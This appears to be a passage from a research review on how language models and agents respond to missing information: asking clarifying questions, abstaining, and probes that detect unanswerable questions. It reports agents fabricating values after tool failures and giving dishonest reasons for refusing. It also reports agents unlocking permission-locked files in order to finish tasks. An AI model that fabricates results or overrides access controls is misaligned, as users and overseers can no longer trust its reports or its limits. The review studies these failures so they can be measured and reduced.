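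A judge model reviewed the trials in which agents had asked at least one question. It found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of these trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 12% and Gemini 3 Flash in 8%. It also found that Flash asked too little in 31%, Pro in 27% and GPT-5.2 in 21%. The models therefore differed more in how often they asked too much than in how often they asked too little. However, the review left out trials with no questions, which include the clearest cases of asking too little. GPT-5.2's extra questions weren't always useful, since Sonnet gained just as much on the tool-use tasks with fewer than half as many.

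Sonnet asked 266 questions on the tool-use tasks when a note added to its instructions described the user as sitting beside it and waiting to help, and 124 when the note described the user as very busy. Its gain in partial credit was 26 points with the waiting user and 17 with the busy one. It also asked more when the need was greater, from about one question per trial on critical tasks with the waiting user to about one in every five trials on benign tasks with the busy user.

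How often agents ask also depends on the experimental set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran three of the models on office tasks from the same collection. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, all well below the rates in the table. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions on average, and Sonnet asked its first halfway through. By then, an agent may already have made the change it needed to ask about.

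### The details worth asking for

Agents also need to ask about the right things. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied reports of software bugs, which often leave out details that a programmer needs. They derived six types of missing information from experts' notes on 112 badly underspecified reports. They removed different combinations of these types from complete reports and gave 700 of the shortened reports to a coding agent that could not ask questions. The agent fixed 44% of the bugs with the complete reports and 24% with the shortened ones.

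They estimated how much each type mattered using Shapley values, which divide credit for a prediction by averaging how much each piece of information changes it when added to different combinations of the others. The table gives each type's share of the total.

| Type of information | Example | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|
| The error | The message shown when the program crashes | 34% |
| Implementation | Which function to change | 18% |
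| Version and environment | The version of a software library | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | A short program that triggers it | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | The output that the program should give | 11% |
| External references | Documentation that the report relies on | 7% |

The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact order may not hold, but it makes sense for error messages to be at the top because they often point to the faulty part of the code. Version information was missing from only 3% of the original reports, but its absence seemed to matter a lot. An agent that asked about the most common gaps would therefore not necessarily ask about the most important ones.

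The user also has to know the answer. Someone reporting a bug can usually copy an error message but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the questions that GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano asked about 250 shortened bug reports. A simulated user answered each model's questions from the complete reports, and the same coding agent then tried to fix the bugs.

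| | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Answerable questions | Questions about the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 30% | 5.2 | 34% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 5.1 | 37% | 10% |
| Complete report | 42% | – | – | – |

GPT-5's questions led to about 15 more repairs than GPT-5 nano's, although both models asked almost the same number. This is some evidence that more capable models ask better questions, but both were prompted to ask, so the result doesn't show whether either would have noticed the gaps unprompted. CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to ask useful questions, did about as well as GPT-5 with only three questions per report.

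### Missing files and broken tools

Information can also go missing partway through a task, when a file has disappeared or a tool returns nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by asking models for exact values from fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance. The models had to call a tool to get the value, but the tool never returned a usable one. Because the systems were fictional, no model could know the answer from training.

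Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, always reported the problem honestly when the tool returned an error. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45% of responses were dishonest, meaning that the model gave a value without warning or invented a reason for refusing. The rate was 23% when the value was garbled and 4% when the result was cut off before the value. A garbled string may be easier to mistake for an answer because it appears where the answer should be.

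Smaller models had higher rates of dishonest answers. Telling models to base their answers on the tool's output, a common instruction in real products, increased how often they made up values or repeated bad ones, by 15 points in gpt-oss-20b and 6 points in gpt-oss-120b. Requiring Gemini to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked cut its dishonest responses from 14% to under 1%. So Gemini could usually recognise these failures when told what to look for, though it often didn't mention them otherwise.

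*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) gave agents longer tasks with real files, databases and programs, and introduced nine kinds of fault, such as missing files, denied permissions and incomplete data. The agents usually had another way to get the information. In the table, "honest failure" includes runs that ended without an answer, and the last column is calculated from the others.

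| | Correct | Made-up or unsupported answer | Honest failure | Made-up share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% | 17% |

The larger Llama model made up fewer answers than the smaller one, mostly because it solved more tasks. When it failed, it made up an answer only slightly less often than the smaller model did. Claude Haiku solved almost as many tasks as DeepSeek-V4, but made up an answer in about half of its failures.

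Agents made up answers most often when data was incomplete. Across the four models, this happened in 38% of runs with incomplete data, compared with 11% when a file or other resource was missing and 15% when the system denied permission. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. With incomplete data, the 70B Llama model made up answers more often than it failed honestly, while the 8B model did the reverse. A more capable agent can get further with partial data, which gives it more chances to produce a plausible but wrong total.

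The researchers then kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. DeepSeek-V4 made up an answer in 25% of runs when the data was incomplete and in none when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. For Llama 8B, the rates were 37% and 33%. This suggests that capable agents respond much better to a failure they can see, but still often miss one that looks like a normal result. Telling agents never to make up values reduced made-up answers overall, but not when the data was incomplete. An agent that mistakes half a file for the whole file has no reason to think the instruction applies.

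When a tool returns only half a file, the result may contain no sign that the rest is missing, so an agent can't be faulted for missing the problem from that result alone. But unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent can count the rows another way or read the file with a different tool. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) finds that in 91% of runs where a tool returned incomplete or corrupted data, agents repeated the call at most once. It also finds that agents recovered more often when they noticed a fault. This link is weaker among runs of the same model, so it partly reflects differences between models in how often they notice faults.

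An agent can also be too ready to fix a problem by itself. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on tasks with locked files rose from 10% to 82%, and Llama 8B's rose from 0% to 4%. They count unlocking a file as a successful recovery, which is reasonable if somebody locked it by accident. But in an office, somebody may have locked it on purpose. The agent would see the same error message either way, so being able to unlock files gives it more reason to ask first.

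### Robots that should say "I don't know"

A household robot may have to answer questions from what it has seen so far. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, give the example of someone asking a robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. If the robot hasn't visited the bathroom and answers "dry", the person may slip. When the researchers asked 50 people to write questions about videos of homes, 32% of the questions lacked the information needed to answer them.

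One test pairs 1,636 questions that a robot should decline with 1,636 that it can answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 43% of the questions it should have, the highest share of any model in the main comparison, while people declined 91%. It declined 86% of questions about things it couldn't see or measure, such as who put a vase on a table, but only 4% of questions with an unclear reference, such as what is on "the white cabinet" when there are several. It may have picked one of the cabinets and answered about that.

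Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models abstain better within the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families, but that size does not predict abstention across families. GPT-5 abstained on 22% of the questions it should have declined (its recall) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1%, both below the small Qwen3-VL-4B at 27%. Even within Qwen3-VL, recall did not rise steadily with size. Because the test has equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient questions, we can calculate the false-abstention rate from the published recall and precision, then use that rate and recall to calculate d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias).

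| Qwen3-VL | Abstained, insufficient | Abstained, sufficient | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 24% | 12% | 0.46 | 0.95 |
| 4B | 28% | 7% | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| 8B | 34% | 7% | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| 32B | 31% | 4% | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| 2B, with reasoning | 26% | 9% | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| 4B, with reasoning | 27% | 6% | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| 8B, with reasoning | 27% | 5% | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| 32B, with reasoning | 22% | 2% | 1.28 | 1.42 |

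Sensitivity, the ability to tell insufficient questions from sufficient ones, rose with every increase in model size, both with and without reasoning. The largest reasoning model had the highest sensitivity but the lowest recall, because it had a higher threshold for abstaining. Some of the differences between neighbouring sizes are small enough to be due to chance, but the overall rise from 2 to 32 billion parameters is large. The rise in sensitivity supports the claim about size within a family better than the recall results do.

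Prompting, by contrast, made Qwen2.5-VL-7B abstain much more often without making it better at judging when it should. When told that a question might require abstention, the model abstained on 76% of the insufficient questions, up from 29%, but also on 58% of the sufficient ones, up from 9%.

A robot that can move may search for an answer when it should ask what the question means. If the user hasn't said which pillow they mean, searching more rooms may find more pillows without showing which one the user meant. When a robot exploring a simulated home was given questions it should have declined, its rate of reaching the right place fell from 77% to 61%, and it processed 43% more video frames. Some of its journeys became longer and others ended too early.

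## Do models register the gap internally and answer anyway?

A model that answers a question that lacks necessary information may have missed the gap, or it may have registered the gap and answered anyway, as Gemini seems to have done in the tests by Sethi and colleagues. If larger models get better at registering gaps but don't abstain more often, studies that measure only abstention won't detect the improvement.

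### What a linear probe can show

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one of these lists. To build one for missing context, a researcher could run a model on hundreds of dosage questions that give the animal's weight and hundreds that leave it out, and record the activations at the end of each question. The probe then calculates

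p(insufficient) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The researcher fits w and b on some of the questions and tests the probe on the rest. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random insufficient question above a random sufficient one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

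A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates the two kinds of question. This is limited evidence that the model registers the gap, because the prompt either includes the animal's weight or leaves it out, and we would expect the activations to contain that information in some form. The probe may also have learned some other difference between the two sets, such as how many digits the questions contain. Researchers check for this by training a second classifier on the words alone, or by testing the probe on questions from another source. Even a probe that passes both checks doesn't show that the model uses the information. To show that, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

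### Signals of answerability

*Knowing When Not to Answer* tests probes that read the activations of six open models, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, before the model writes anything. When the training and test questions came from the same collection, the average AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. The results on SUM, a collection of mathematics problems, are the most convincing because each problem is paired with a nearly identical unanswerable copy. A classifier given only the words scored 0.24 on SUM, which is worse than guessing. On SelfAware, which contains questions that nobody can answer, the same approach scored 0.94, so a high probe score there is weak evidence.

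Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, also tested whether such a signal affects behaviour. They gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B questions with passages that did or did not contain the answer. At several points in each model, they calculated

v = average activations on unanswerable questions − average activations on answerable questions

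Each v is a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers added each v to the model's activations and kept the one that most increased the probability of a reply beginning with "unanswerable". They then classified new questions by how far the model's activations pointed in that direction.

On questions from the same collection, this method caught 84% of the unanswerable questions for Llama and 82% for Gemma, slightly fewer than an ordinary probe (87% and 86%). On other collections, the ordinary probe's detection rate fell by an average of 30%, while this method's fell by 7%. The direction also affects behaviour, since adding enough of it made the models abstain in 96% of cases, and removing it pushed them to answer even when the passage was insufficient. But because Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for how well it made the models produce the word "unanswerable", it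 may represent the decision to abstain as much as the missing information.

### How far the signals carry

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, probes trained on one dataset worked well on another with the same kind of gap. They scored 0.77 to 0.97 between two sets of mathematics problems and 0.77 to 0.90 between two sets of questions about passages. Scores between mathematics problems and passage questions varied much more with the model and the layer. Probes trained on SelfAware scored only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM, which suggests that models represent questions nobody can answer separately from problems with a missing number. However, when the researchers removed the part of the activations that the wording could predict, the score rose above 0.65 in three of the six models, and they leave open whether the two signals are separate.

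Probes trained on single questions failed in conversations where a user revealed a task's requirements one at a time. In 74% to 98% of these conversations, the probes indicated one or two turns too early that the model had enough information. Probes trained on the conversations themselves scored about 0.93, partly because the model was more likely to have enough information by later turns. Among turns at the same position, they scored 0.76 to 0.86, and a classifier given only the user's words did about as well.

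The researchers then used these conversation probes to decide when four of the models should ask a clarifying question. Between 74% and 88% of the questions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% for questions asked at random times. Compared with leaving the models alone, using the probes improved the final results of two models, made no clear difference to one and harmed the fourth. Asking exactly when information was missing would have raised success by at most another 8 points. The models' main difficulty in these conversations was using the replies.

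### Reasoning that notes a gap and ends in an answer

A model's written reasoning can also show that it detected the gap. In May 2026, Gu and colleagues reported that leading reasoning models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions, although they solved most complete ones. A judge model also checked whether two open models recognised in their reasoning that something was missing, and it agreed with human labels on about 96% of responses. The table includes a version whose prompt told the model to check for missing information before solving the problem.

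| | Detected the gap | Abstained | Abstained after detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| Same model, told to check | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Same model, told to check | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |

Without the instruction, both models answered in about three fifths of the cases where they had noted the gap. But most of their answers came when they hadn't noted one. Of every 100 underspecified questions, Qwen3 answered 47 without noting a gap and 32 after noting one. For the DeepSeek model, the figures were 55 and 27. Even if both models had never answered after noting a gap, they would still have answered about half of the questions.

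The instruction to check mainly helped the models act on gaps they had noted, and it lowered accuracy on complete questions by only about 3 points. So the models could abstain, but didn't treat abstaining as the expected response. Training can further reduce how often models detect a gap but answer anyway.

Some models may recognise that a problem is unanswerable without committing to that conclusion. In their study of unanswerable mathematics, Liu and colleagues interrupted failed responses partway through the reasoning and demanded an immediate answer. The model said "I don't know" at some point in more than half of the responses that would otherwise have run to the length limit. This was less common in responses that would have ended in a made-up answer, though among those it was more common in larger models. Models could also often explain why a problem was unanswerable when asked, but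 that request tells them something is wrong.

### Ambiguity that models report only when asked

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, had models answer questions and separately judge whether each question was ambiguous, then compared the two. They used 575 ambiguous questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version, and 425 clear ones. The table shows the results when models were given no supporting documents. The sensitivity, d′, is calculated from the two columns of judgments.

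| | Judged ambiguous, ambiguous questions | Judged ambiguous, clear questions | d′ | Asked for clarification, ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.65 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.55 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 49% | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 0.63 | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 0.19 | 4.9% |
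| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 68% | 0.04 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68% | 63% | 0.13 | 0.3% |

In the three commercial pairs, the higher-tier model was better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, although the difference between the GPT-4.1 models could be due to chance. None of the higher-tier models asked for clarification more often than the lower-tier model in its pair. This is the best evidence here that detection can improve with size while behaviour stays the same, but it comes from older models whose sizes the companies have not published. The Qwen pair doesn't fit the pattern, since neither model could tell the two kinds of question apart.

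"Knowing" is also a strong word for a d′ of 0.65. GPT-4.1 called about half of the clear questions ambiguous, and about half of the questions that annotators had rewritten to have only one meaning. A model can also respond well to an ambiguous question without asking for clarification. For example, it could name the actress in each version of *Annie*, and the judge would count that as an answer.

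Models asked clarifying questions even less often when given relevant passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages made most models more likely to judge a question clear, and generally didn't help models recognise ambiguous ones.

### Probes for the decision to answer

Hao and Floresca trained probes to predict whether MedGemma would answer or abstain at the boundary where its reliable accuracy had collapsed. The probes had an AUROC between 0.895 and 0.994 for retinal photographs and medical scans with noise or blur, the highest probe scores for damaged images. They couldn't train a probe for skin lesions, because MedGemma never abstained on them at the boundary.

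These scores don't show that MedGemma registers when an image is insufficient. The labels were the model's own choices to answer or abstain, and all the images in each test had the same level of damage. If MedGemma answered from a scan too blurred to read, a perfect probe would predict that it was going to answer. Activations from the undamaged images already predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, so part of the signal was there before the images were damaged. The samples were also small, with only 17 abstentions in the test of blurred scans. To test whether a probe can detect insufficiency, researchers would need experts to label which images were sufficient. They could then check whether the probe flagged the insufficient images that the model answered from.

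Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs that a model's answer doesn't depend on the image it was given. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the with-image reply "mirage-like" if both replies gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model pointed out the missing image or expressed uncertainty because of it. They also rephrased the questions to find pairs about the same picture with opposite labels, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

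When trained on these pairs from three collections, the probes were right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 65% and 52%, so the activations held a little more information than the wording. Probes that compared activations with and without the image did better, at 92% and 77%, but the labels came from the same comparison, so some of that accuracy is expected. The probes were also run on activations from finished replies, so they don't show what the model registered before it answered.

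Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that two processes produce mirages. A model may answer from clues in the question and ignore the image, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there, like the likely image in Ahmed and colleagues' formula. In the second case, the model would be using the invented content as evidence, so it wouldn't be answering despite having registered a gap.

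The probes worked best on radiology questions, where 98% of the questions with mirage-like answers seemed to require the image, compared with 58% and 50% in the other two collections. The researchers take this as support for their idea that there are two processes. But the probes did no better when the researchers separated the questions in those two collections by whether they required the image, so the idea remains a hypothesis.

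### Confidence signals that drive abstention

The decision to abstain seems to depend heavily on an internal confidence signal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. They measured each model's confidence when it had to choose an answer, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. They modelled the choice as

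P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

Confidence had about ten times as large an effect on the choice to abstain as the alternatives tested, which included the question's topic and wording. A further experiment tested whether confidence caused that choice, using the direction between Gemma 3 27B's activations on low- and high-confidence questions. Pushing the activations towards high confidence made the model abstain less, and pushing them the other way made it abstain more.

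The confidence that models stated in words also predicted abstention, even after the researchers accounted for answer probabilities, which were a better guide to whether an answer was right. The strength of a model's preference for an answer therefore doesn't fully explain when it abstains.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, controlled the strength of the evidence. In one task, a model chose which of two patches had the higher contrast, and the researchers varied the difference. They measured confidence as the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, this confidence predicted correct answers better than the contrast difference did (AUROC 0.907 versus 0.864). Even among images with equally strong evidence, the model was right more often when it was more confident. When models could abstain,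 they withheld their least confident answers, which raised the accuracy of the rest to nearly 100%.

Abstention can therefore depend on how confident a particular image makes the model, not just on the experimenter's measure of the evidence. Relying on confidence works well when neither answer is much more likely in advance. But a model with a strong prior, like the larger one in the dog-and-cat example, can follow its confidence perfectly and still not register that the photograph is missing. In the first of the two studies, every question had a correct answer among the options, so low confidence indicated missing knowledge rather than an insufficient question.

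Output confidence can also be misleading when used to detect gaps. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared probes with the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply. Uncertainty separated hesitant errors from confident ones better than the probes did. But when the comparison included abstentions, the probes did better in all three models, and uncertainty was close to or below chance in two. One likely reason is that a model can have very low uncertainty about the first word when its reply begins with "I don't know".

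### Probe scores and abstention by size

Liu and colleagues provide the closest comparison, within a model family, of internal signals and abstention in the models' answers. Their probes read activations throughout the reasoning, and most were more than 80% accurate by the end. When a probe indicated that a problem was unanswerable, their system then warned the model that information might be missing and told it to stop if its reasoning depended on that information. The table shows the results on SUM.

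| | Abstained normally | Abstained with the intervention | Right on answerable problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% → 65% |

The intervention almost eliminated the differences between sizes. The smaller models apparently had a signal nearly as useful as the larger ones' but were less likely to act on it without help. The commercial models that Su and Cardie tested showed the reverse pattern, in which recognition improved but behaviour didn't.

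The strongly worded warning probably accounted for much of the effect, though, so the final rates don't measure the probes alone. On the easier UMWP problems, the 7-billion-parameter R1 model even had a higher final rate than the 14-billion one, 77% to 60%. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* also tested the method on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with a prompt that already told the model to stop if information was missing. The abstention score was 0.794 without the probe and 0.792 with it.

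Other comparisons of probes across model sizes don't include a matching comparison of the models' behaviour. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, probes on Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher than probes on Gemma 4 12B when trained and tested on the same collection (0.98 against 0.96), but lower when tested on a different collection (0.76 against 0.81). The researchers didn't measure how often the larger model abstained.

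Probe scores can also change with model size for reasons unrelated to missing information. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the error of probes for concepts such as truth and sycophancy in larger models. For the 72-billion-parameter model, 73% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error, compared with 18% when the error was assumed to stay the same as in the 3-billion-parameter model. A comparison of answerability probes across model sizes should therefore include a probe for an unrelated concept as a control.

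When researchers compare models from different families by behaviour alone, larger models show little advantage in abstaining correctly. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested 20 open models on questions with retrieved documents. Larger models answered more questions correctly (a rank correlation of 0.60 with the number of parameters), but the correlation between size and correct abstention was only 0.21, which could easily be due to chance. Without probes of the models' internal states, we can't tell whether the larger models missed the gaps or registered them and answered anyway.

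## How much of the difference comes from training and not from size?

Developers who release a model in several sizes rarely change only the number of parameters. The larger version may also have more training data, a different image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) or a different final round of training. If it abstains more often than the smaller version, any of these could be the reason. Researchers can isolate the effect of training by changing only how they train a model of a fixed size.

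### Released families as a test of size

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks on which larger vision-language models do worse than smaller ones from the same family. They gave 19 models from four families the same 29,386 questions, divided into subtasks such as jigsaw puzzles and organic chemistry. They counted a case whenever a smaller model got at least five more questions right than a larger one on a subtask with at least 20 questions.

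They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons. Some of the gaps were large. Qwen3-VL-4B solved 84% of the jigsaw puzzles, while the 30-billion-parameter version solved 60%. On university questions about the mechanics of materials, InternVL3.5's score rose unevenly from 28% at 1 billion parameters to 62% at 38 billion, then fell to 28% at 241 billion.

These are exceptions, though, since the larger model was ahead in 74.8% of the comparisons. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model beat the largest by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Many of the narrower leads may be due to chance, since only 133 of the 375 cases were statistically significant at the usual threshold, even without correcting for the number of comparisons. When the models reasoned step by step, the smaller one kept a lead of five or more questions in only 96 cases. Some leads would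 have shrunk in any new test, because the researchers had picked the cases in which the smaller model was ahead.

Saxena and colleagues warn that models in one family can differ in their image encoder, training data, image processing and alignment (later training in how to respond). It can also be unclear which model is larger. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model that beat it at jigsaws. Excluding models of this type still leaves 193 cases.

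All of this concerns accuracy on complete questions, so it doesn't show whether larger models notice missing information. But studies of abstention compare the same kinds of model families, so they also can't easily separate the effect of size from that of training. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model diagnosed fewer flawed mathematics problems than the 4-billion-parameter one, and any of these differences between the models could have been the cause.

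### Reasoning training at a fixed size

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen 2.5 32B. The first model in each pair was made by giving the second reasoning training. This training lowered abstention by 24% on average, whereas a fifty-fold increase in the size of Llama had hardly changed it. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training is meant to improve performance. s1.1 still answered more of the complete questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 did, so the training had otherwise worked.

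The models may notice gaps in the input as well as before but abstain less often when they do, like the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B in the robot test by Wu and colleagues.

Kirichenko and colleagues investigated which part of training matters by testing Tülu 3, a series whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. It starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which only continues text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example replies, and preference training makes it favour the better of two replies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a reward for correctly solving mathematics problems and other tasks that a program can check.

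Supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised abstention recall on most kinds of unanswerable question, but recall on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning examples included few prompts with missing context. Reinforcement learning then lowered recall again, and they suggest that rewarding definite correct answers discourages the model from expressing uncertainty. The results were similar for the 70-billion-parameter version.

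Longer reasoning did not help either. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With higher limits, it solved more of the complete problems, but it abstained on incomplete ones about as often on GSM8K-Abstain and less often on UMWP. DeepSeek R1 Distill showed the same trend, but results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed when the researchers varied its "reasoning effort" setting. At the lowest limits, some abstentions may have occurred because the model had to stop before it reached an answer, not because it noticed that information was missing.

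### Reasoning models in 2026

Reasoning still lowers abstention in many open models, though less consistently than the 2025 result suggests. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* compares reasoning and standard versions of six models, including Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. The standard versions were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones, mainly because of four of the six pairs. The reverse was true of the reasoning versions. Part of this reversal could come from the reasoning versions solving more questions, so it doesn't show exactly how much worse they became at abstaining. The reasoning models that mentioned missing information did so within about the first quarter of their reasoning, and then carried on.

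*DeclineCraft* includes 13 open models that can run with reasoning on or off. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, so size can't explain a difference between them. The questions concern features of the video game *Minecraft* that appeared after the cut-off date for the supporting documents. When the models had no documents, switching on reasoning lowered correct abstention in eight of them, by 14 percentage points on average, and reliably raised it in none. With documents, the effect varied by model.

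Many of the lost abstentions turned into denials that the feature existed. One question asks how much protection copper horse armor gives. The item is real, but the documents covered only older kinds of armor. Qwen3 32B with reasoning on replied that the game had no such item, so it would give 0 points of protection. The finding about reasoning changes under a more lenient rule that counts such denials as abstention. The questions asked without documents also test missing knowledge more than missing context. The results on them show that reasoning can lead a model to a firm conclusion that it has no evidence for.

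*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, Qwen models abstained slightly less and were slightly more accurate with reasoning switched on. Reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention, as GPT-5's results on missing charts showed.

### What the scoring rewards

A short calculation shows why Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for much of this guessing. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, and a guess has probability p of being right, then

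expected score of a guess = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A blank scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. This holds even for a model that gives its guess at a dog's dose only a 5% chance. Much of the field scores models this way. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces unwarranted guessing to both next-word prediction and tests of accuracy.

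Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the instructions. If the target is t, a test can enforce it by deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a target of 75%, the deduction is three points. A model of any size can follow such a rule, and they reject the idea that only larger models can avoid making things up.

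However, a confidence target would not teach a model to notice missing context, because a strong prior can make the model confident enough in an unsupported guess to exceed the target. To reward noticing, developers have to include questions that lack sufficient context and give credit for abstaining on them.

Gu and colleagues did this with two reasoning models. On a question with missing information, abstaining earned one point and any answer earned nothing. On a complete question, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer nothing, and abstaining lost a point. Let s be the probability that information is missing, and p the chance of answering correctly if it isn't. Abstaining earns s − (1 − s) on average, and answering earns (1 − s)p, so abstaining pays when

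s > (1 + p) / (2 + p)

For a model that solves 90% of complete questions, the threshold is about 66%. The model's best choice now depends mostly on whether information is missing, and a plausible guess at the missing number gets no credit.

With this reward, abstention on insufficient questions rose from 21.1% to 63.6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking and from 18.6% to 52.7% in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. False abstention stayed at or below 1%. Reinforcement learning reduced abstention in Tülu 3, where the reward covered only tasks with checkable answers. The models and training details also differ, but the contrast suggests that the problem is what developers reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

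Gu and colleagues also developed a stricter method, Judge-Then-Solve, in which the model must first write whether the question contains enough information and stop if it doesn't. The table gives sensitivity (d′) and reluctance to abstain (c), calculated from the abstention rates.

| | Abstained, information missing | Abstained, complete | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, simple reward | 63.6% | 1.0% | 2.67 | 0.99 |
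| Qwen3-30B, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4% | 5.3% | 2.21 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek 14B, simple reward | 52.7% | 0.6% | 2.58 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek 14B, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 7.6% | 2.63 | 0.12 |

Judge-Then-Solve increased abstention mainly by making the models more willing to abstain, and it didn't clearly make them better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. *DeclineCraft* found a similar trade-off in three models trained specifically to abstain. Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89% of the unanswerable questions, up from 36% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 44% of the answerable ones.

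For agents, the training reward can be based on the result of the task. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Qwen3-4B continue a conversation from the same point many times, sometimes after asking the user a question and sometimes without asking. The average difference in outcome is the value of asking, and the training used it to teach the agent which questions are worth the user's time. The trained agent was 6.5 percentage points more accurate at judging whether a request was underspecified than the best alternative method at the same model size.

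### Training on blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues had traced mirages to a lack of training examples without a valid image, so they added some. They trained ten vision-language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage adjusted only the connection between the image encoder and the language model, so that each question matched its own image better than other images. The second stage used 3,000 questions, each paired with the right image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from another domain. This stage trained the models to answer when given the right image and to decline when given any of the other three.

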